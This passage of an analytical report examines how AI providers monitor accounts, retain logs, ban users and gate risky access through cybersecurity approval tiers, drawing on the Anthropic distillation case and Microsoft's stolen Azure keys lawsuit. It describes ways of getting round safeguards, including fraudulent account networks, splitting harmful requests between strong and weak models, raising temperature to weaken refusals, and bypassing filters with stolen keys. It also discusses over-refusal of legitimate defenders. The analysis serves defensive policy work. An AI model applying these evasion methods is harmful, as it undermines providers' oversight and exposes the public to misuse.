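Anthropic has published detailed evidence of monitoring across accounts, though for a different kind of misuse. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they used the answers for distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs.

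That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which probably wouldn't stand out by itself. Many of the prompts also looked harmless. Anthropic noticed that the prompts were repetitive and concentrated on a few abilities, and that some accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. It used network addresses and request metadata to work out who was responsible. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running.

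The same report shows that banning one account does little to stop an organised group. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the suspicious requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. At one query a minute each, 20,000 accounts could send the 40 million queries in the OpenAI example in less than a day and a half.

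Anthropic's distillation report doesn't mention decoding parameters. OWASP includes them in the context worth logging, and Carlini and colleagues discuss one of them, logit bias, but neither reports a test of a detector. For a 2025 report on other kinds of misuse, Anthropic relied on classifiers and software that summarises large numbers of conversations, both of which analyse content.

Two later reports suggest limits to what providers can learn from logs. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the sophistication of an operation no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI gives people skills they didn't have before. Unusual decoding settings are probably no more reliable as a sign of an expert attacker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that people sometimes use different companies' models at different stages of an operation,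 so each provider may have only part of the record.

Some misuse leaves no trace in the parameter settings. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers a variant of the piecemeal requests that Glukhov and colleagues described, in which a user asks a strong model only for the harmless-looking pieces and gets the rest from a weaker model that doesn't refuse. The strong model never refuses these requests, so the user has no reason to change its temperature or suppress its refusals.

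### Who keeps the records

A provider can compare requests only if someone stores them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of prompts and answers for its most capable models, including for organisations that previously had an agreement to store nothing. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works, which is visible only across requests. Fable 5.2 returns an error if the customer hasn't turned retention on.

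By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. When automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Some customers objected to the data retention requirement, and companies such as Microsoft restricted their own use of the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic has only partly dropped the requirement. Its *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default for Fable 5.2, although eligible customers can temporarily use the model with no retention while they wait for a new monitoring system. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes this system, which keeps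 the monitoring data on cloud infrastructure that the customer controls.

OpenAI previewed a similar system in August 2026. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes software that will look for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. In another version, OpenAI stores the content but only the customer has the keys to decrypt it. If the software detects a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity but can't read the prompts or answers. Customers can choose to share them if they want to appeal.

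This protects privacy but makes false alarms harder to deal with. In the example with 10,089 flags, OpenAI's staff couldn't read the conversations to find the 90 misusers. They would have to rely on automated signals and the customer's own investigation, and a customer who was misusing the model would have no reason to investigate honestly. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals and incident handling among the problems such systems raise.

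Records of decoding parameters could be less intrusive than records of conversations, because a temperature setting reveals almost nothing about a customer's business. The provider could also store a hash of each prompt instead of its text, which would detect exact copies but miss reworded versions. Logit biases are more sensitive, because a list of banned words might include a competitor's name or an unreleased product. In its rules on where it stores data, OpenAI already treats the formats that customers supply for structured output as system data, like billing information, rather than customer content.

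If the log covers only 30 days, someone who spreads a few attempts over several months may never have more than one in it at a time, though thousands of attempts would still be conspicuous.

### How much a ban slows someone down

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to quantify the effect of bans in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system keeps risk below a stated level. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and finally bans the account. In serious cases, the developer also reports the user to the authorities.

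The developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get harmful answers despite the safeguards, and records how long each success takes. Banning the testers would waste their time and make the results erratic. The developer therefore lets them continue, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds the time needed to get a new account to their recorded time. A separate team measures that delay by trying to get new accounts despite identity checks. Experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team can't try.

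The results go into an equation for how much longer a harmful project takes:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of requests the person has completed, $Q$ is the number per day they could complete without safeguards, and $E(r)$ is the extra time they spend on evading the safeguards, including bans. The two functions give the chance of success after a given time, with safeguards ($p_{\text{post}}$) and without them ($p_{\text{pre}}$). In other words, the person reaches the same chance of success, but later. The yearly risk with version $A$ of the model is

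$$R(A) = aD\int_0^\infty p_A(t)\, f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the expected number of attempts per year, $D$ is the expected damage from a success, and $f_T$ describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist if it hadn't released the model.

Suppose a project needs 100 answers at five a day, and anyone who gets them all has a 30% chance of success. Evading the refusals and classifiers takes ten extra days. The person loses four accounts, and each takes five days to replace. The third column contains invented figures for how many people would persist that long.

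| | Days needed | People who persist | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 50% | 15% |
| Safeguards without bans | 30 | 30% | 9% |
| Safeguards with bans | 50 | 10% | 3% |

Bans cut the risk by two-thirds in this example, but only because each new account takes five days. If it took an hour, the bans would barely reduce the risk.

Most inputs to the real calculation are also judgements. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long people would keep trying, and how likely they would be to succeed without the model. They use tests of the model's abilities to estimate $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $Q$. Only $E(r)$ comes from testing the safeguards, and its figure for bans depends partly on expert opinion.

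The equations also rely on simplifying assumptions, including that attempts are independent, that the model affects risk only by saving time, and that people send the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they think a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

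It also applies only to slow projects. The safety case defines an attempt as more than two weeks of work and gives the developer a month to respond when the risk rises. If one or two answers were enough to cause serious harm, a ban would come too late.

The safety case is about novices with less than $30,000, who would find it much harder to replace an account than the networks Anthropic described would. How much harder depends on what the provider requires to open a new one.

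## Do approval tiers keep risky access in safe hands?

Approval tiers let a provider limit risky access to approved customers. Anthropic and OpenAI run such schemes for cybersecurity work, and their requirements would probably deter most casual misusers. It's hard to judge how well the schemes work, because the companies' pages about them give no figures for misuse by approved customers or for mistaken rejections. A Microsoft lawsuit also shows that a provider can check its customers and still not control who later uses their credentials.

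### What a tier can restrict and check

An approval tier can restrict access to a model, a looser set of filters or a particular setting. The first two often overlap. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, so approval for Mythos mainly changes which safeguards apply. OpenAI loosens the safeguards on some of its ordinary models for approved customers, and also trains separate cybersecurity models only for those customers.

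Before granting access, a provider can check who the applicant is, which organisation they work for, what they want to do, and whether they can keep the access secure. An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to return. Purpose is the hardest to check because applicants describe it themselves, so providers also ask for evidence of past work, which is harder to fake.

### A tier for decoding parameters

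Neither company lists wider decoding settings among the benefits of approval. A provider that wanted to offer them could use levels like these:

| Level | What the provider checks | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Ordinary account details | Temperature up to 1; a list of words to ban, except those a refusal needs |
| Verified accounts | Identity and a secure login | Temperature up to 2, with a refusal gate |
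| By application | Purpose, past work and security | Logit bias or logprobs, but not both in one request |

The first level suits most developers, who seldom need a temperature above 1. In Howard and colleagues' tests, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 roughly doubled the share of refusals that failed within ten tries. The second level would allow these higher temperatures only for people who had given their names, which would prevent many of the extra failures. An identity check doesn't stop anyone from making ten quick attempts, so the second level works mostly by deterrence.

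Logit bias and logprobs belong in the top approval tier because of the leaks described earlier. The provider could also limit the number of queries per prompt that use logit bias.

A provider might reasonably decide that an approval tier isn't worth running, because reviewing applications costs money and developers have found substitutes for many uses of the decoding settings. Outside auditors who rely on logprobs may have the best reason to apply, but requiring them to get the provider's permission lets the provider choose its own auditors.

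### Who qualifies

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work. Penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, need the second or third.

| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
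| Red Team Access | Authorised testing and developing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also have to give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must prove that the company has an established security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team must also provide certificates, public work or a redacted report. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs a year-old business registration, at least two certified testers and recent evidence of client work.

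Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government review every Specialized Access application together.

OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and reviewing code, while Red covers penetration testing and developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. OpenAI says it also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and that buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Its strongest cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval in addition to Red.

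Both companies restrict what approved customers can do. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference. If a customer exceeds its limit on users in the developer console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI keeps Daybreak off by default, so an approved customer has to turn it on for particular staff or projects.

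Neither company lets approved customers freely pass on their access. A security firm with separate approval can use Claude for client work, provided that the clients see only finished results and never send prompts to the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for partners such as Accenture and Cisco. A tier for decoding parameters could follow the same rule. A company with access to logit bias could then build fixed biases into its app but could not let its own customers choose others.

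### What approval unlocks

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal OpenAI test of how much difference the company's tiers make. The test used advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The table shows how often each model carried out the request.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
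| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model still refused nearly all these requests. Red made a large difference because it gives access to models trained to refuse less. The requests were the kind Red is meant for, so the 2.0% probably understates how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work.

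When a tier removes only the filters, the model's own refusals become the main barrier. Decoding settings that weaken refusals would therefore be more dangerous when an approved customer uses them than when an ordinary one does, because the ordinary customer's answers still have to pass the filters. A provider that wants to offer both looser filters and a free choice of temperature should consider them together, since each may look safe only when the other isn't offered.

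According to Anthropic, its newest models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, have the same limits on temperature, top-p, top-k and prefill, so a customer who passes verification still can't use these settings. Approval under the cybersecurity programme also doesn't loosen the safeguards for other subjects, such as biology, and life scientists have to apply to a separate programme.

Customers without approval seem to lose little for general work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

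### Approval for weaker filters

Microsoft's approval scheme covers the filters on OpenAI models hosted in its Azure cloud. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a US federal court, describes how the service worked at the time. Customers had to meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria to use the service. They could then adjust how strictly the filters treated categories such as violence and hate, but only "trusted customers" with a further approval had full control.

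Customers who handled confidential or regulated data and whose work carried a low risk of misuse could also apply to change the monitoring. Microsoft normally stored prompts and answers for up to 30 days, but it stored none for customers who were approved to turn monitoring off and did so.

Approving the same customer for both weaker filters and weaker monitoring would be risky, because more harmful text would get through and it would be harder to detect. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme requires data retention by default, although organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. Approval for Daybreak doesn't include an exemption from retention, which OpenAI decides separately.

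Google also distinguishes between filters that customers can change and filters that they can't, such as its list of forbidden terms.

### The stolen Azure keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited content. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify the customer. Microsoft concluded that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

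Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024. In February 2025 it named four of them, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company alleges that the group built tools to bypass the safeguards on AI services, sold access and produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into people who created the tools, people who adapted and supplied them, and people who used them. The suppliers often offered several levels of service at different prices. Anyone who bought access this way could use the models without going through Microsoft's checks on new customers.

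Microsoft has said publicly that the group collected credentials that customers had exposed in public places, but the complaint says the precise method used to obtain all the keys is unknown. It notes that programmers sometimes accidentally leave keys in published code, and that at least one defendant had a history on a website that trades in stolen data.

Masada writes in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft cut off the group's access when it found out and added further safeguards. The court allowed the company to seize a website the group relied on. By February 2025, Microsoft was also preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere.

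The case involved images and content filters, but the same weakness would apply to decoding parameters. Microsoft had eligibility criteria, contracts and identity details for the companies that owned the keys, but it couldn't tell from these who was sending a particular request. Monitoring worked better, since Microsoft discovered the theft through the prohibited content.

Microsoft accuses the group of stealing the keys and circumventing the filters. A thief who stole a key from a customer approved for weaker filters would have less to circumvent, so keys to tiers that unlock more are more valuable to thieves.

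### Protecting the key as well as the applicant

A simple calculation shows why theft can matter more than fraudulent applications. Suppose that $M$ misusers apply for a tier and a share $q$ of them get through. The tier also has $A$ honest customers, each with a chance $c$ of losing a key to a thief in a given year. The expected number of customers' access rights in the wrong hands during the year is

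$$N = Mq + Ac$$

With 100 misusers, 2,000 honest customers, $q = 0.1$ and $c = 0.01$, this gives $10 + 20 = 30$. If the provider halves the share of misusers who pass its checks, the total falls to 25. If it halves the chance of theft instead, the total falls to 20. The probabilities are invented, but the theft term grows with every honest customer the provider approves. Many people may also use the same stolen key, as happened in the Azure case.

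Providers can reduce the damage from stolen keys by making them expire. Keys for Anthropic's Defense Access currently last at most seven days. If a seven-day key is equally likely to be stolen at any time, the thief can use it for three and a half days on average. Expiry would interrupt a resale business but hardly affect someone who needs only ten attempts at a high temperature.

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow static or long-lived keys, and the two higher tiers already require customers to turn API keys off in the developer console. Instead, the customer's software proves its identity and receives a temporary credential. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* points out that customers then have no permanent key to leak. Someone who breaks into the customer's systems might still be able to request temporary credentials,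 so the customer's own security also matters.

OpenAI also requires API requests for GPT-6 Cyber to come from a network address on an approved list, so a copied API key alone shouldn't work from a thief's own computer. The physical security keys that OpenAI requires from individuals protect the login to an account, but they can't protect an API key that has already leaked.

A provider could apply the same thinking to decoding parameters by attaching permissions to each credential instead of to the whole account. Suppose a company uses logit bias in a research project and also runs an ordinary chatbot. If the chatbot's credential doesn't permit logit bias, someone who steals it can't use the setting. Dynaseal, described earlier, is one way to do this because its signed keys contain the limits that the provider enforces.

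None of these measures stops an employee of an approved company from misusing the access. To reduce that risk, Anthropic's higher tiers require background checks and limit access to the team named in the application.

### Who is left out

Tiers inevitably exclude some people who would use the access well. An independent researcher can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Red, however skilled they are. A new testing firm may have to wait a year before it can prove itself to Anthropic. A bank can also provide the required security controls, such as company-owned devices and background checks, more easily than a three-person charity can.

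The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives further reasons why an organisation might not qualify. One is the organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI seems more welcoming here, since its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counts defence and law enforcement organisations among its users. The same applicant could therefore get different answers from the two companies.

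Customers can lose access for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the government approved.

Some of these exclusions have a plausible justification. A provider can't easily investigate a stranger in another country, and a mistaken approval for attack tools could do far more harm than a mistaken rejection. This argument is weaker for a setting like temperature, which has many harmless uses, such as writing poetry, that shouldn't require a long application.

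Tiers can also widen access. A provider with only one set of filters has to make it strict enough for the least trustworthy customer, so legitimate users get refused too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many people who defend computer systems were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI has also tried to reduce the financial barrier with a $1 billion commitment that includes subsidised access, training and technical support. It gives priority to groups including essential services, local governments and open-source developers.

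The few first-hand accounts from security researchers are fairly positive. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked by Anthropic's coding tool and getting approval a few days after applying. AppSec Santa (2026) reports being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. Both accounts come from people who succeeded and chose to write about it, so they are little evidence of how often others fail. AppSec Santa also applied before Anthropic introduced its three tiers. Anthropic now says Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

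Approved users may still be refused. Anthropic warns that its filters sometimes block permitted work in every tier, and OpenAI keeps some safeguards even under Red. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* argues that identity checks improve security but may make services harder to use, and that some users may leave as a result.

The two programmes Anthropic names for Mythos 5.2 are for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A researcher studying whether temperature weakens the model's refusals would fit neither, and approval wouldn't restore the temperature setting anyway.

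### The missing numbers

In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, with thousands of users. It doesn't say how many applied, so the figure doesn't show how selective the scheme is. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks of misuse, but judges that the benefit to defenders is worth the risk. Neither OpenAI's announcements nor Anthropic's programme pages report how many customers lost access for breaking the rules.

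Both companies could publish useful figures without exposing anyone, such as how many applications they received, approved and rejected in each tier, and how many approvals they later withdrew. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, so it could also report how many succeeded the second time. A high share would suggest that the first review often turned away people who deserved access, though some applicants would have returned with better evidence.

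A low number of withdrawn approvals could mean that the checks work or that the monitoring misses most misuse. To find out which, a provider could hire testers to apply under false identities and, if approved, imitate misuse. Clymer and colleagues propose a similar test to measure how quickly a banned user can get a new account.

### Running an open-weight model instead

Anyone a hosted provider turns away can download an open-weight model and run it with any settings, which no approval tier covers. People who lack the hardware can rent it, or use a company that hosts such models and still offers the settings.

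For honest researchers, open-weight models are often the better option. They don't need permission to use them, they can keep confidential material on their own machines, and others can repeat their experiments on exactly the same model. But these experiments leave out the provider's own filters, so open weights don't fully replace access to hosted models.

People who intend misuse can also turn to downloadable models, so a tier on a hosted model prevents harm only where that model can do something dangerous that downloadable models can't, or can do it noticeably better. OpenAI makes a related argument that it should approve more defenders quickly, because it expects attackers to have capable models soon whatever it does.

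A strict approval process makes most sense for a provider's most capable model. Once downloadable models can do the same work, misusers have little reason to apply, and the process inconveniences honest customers. The provider could then relax the requirements for that model and keep them for its successor.
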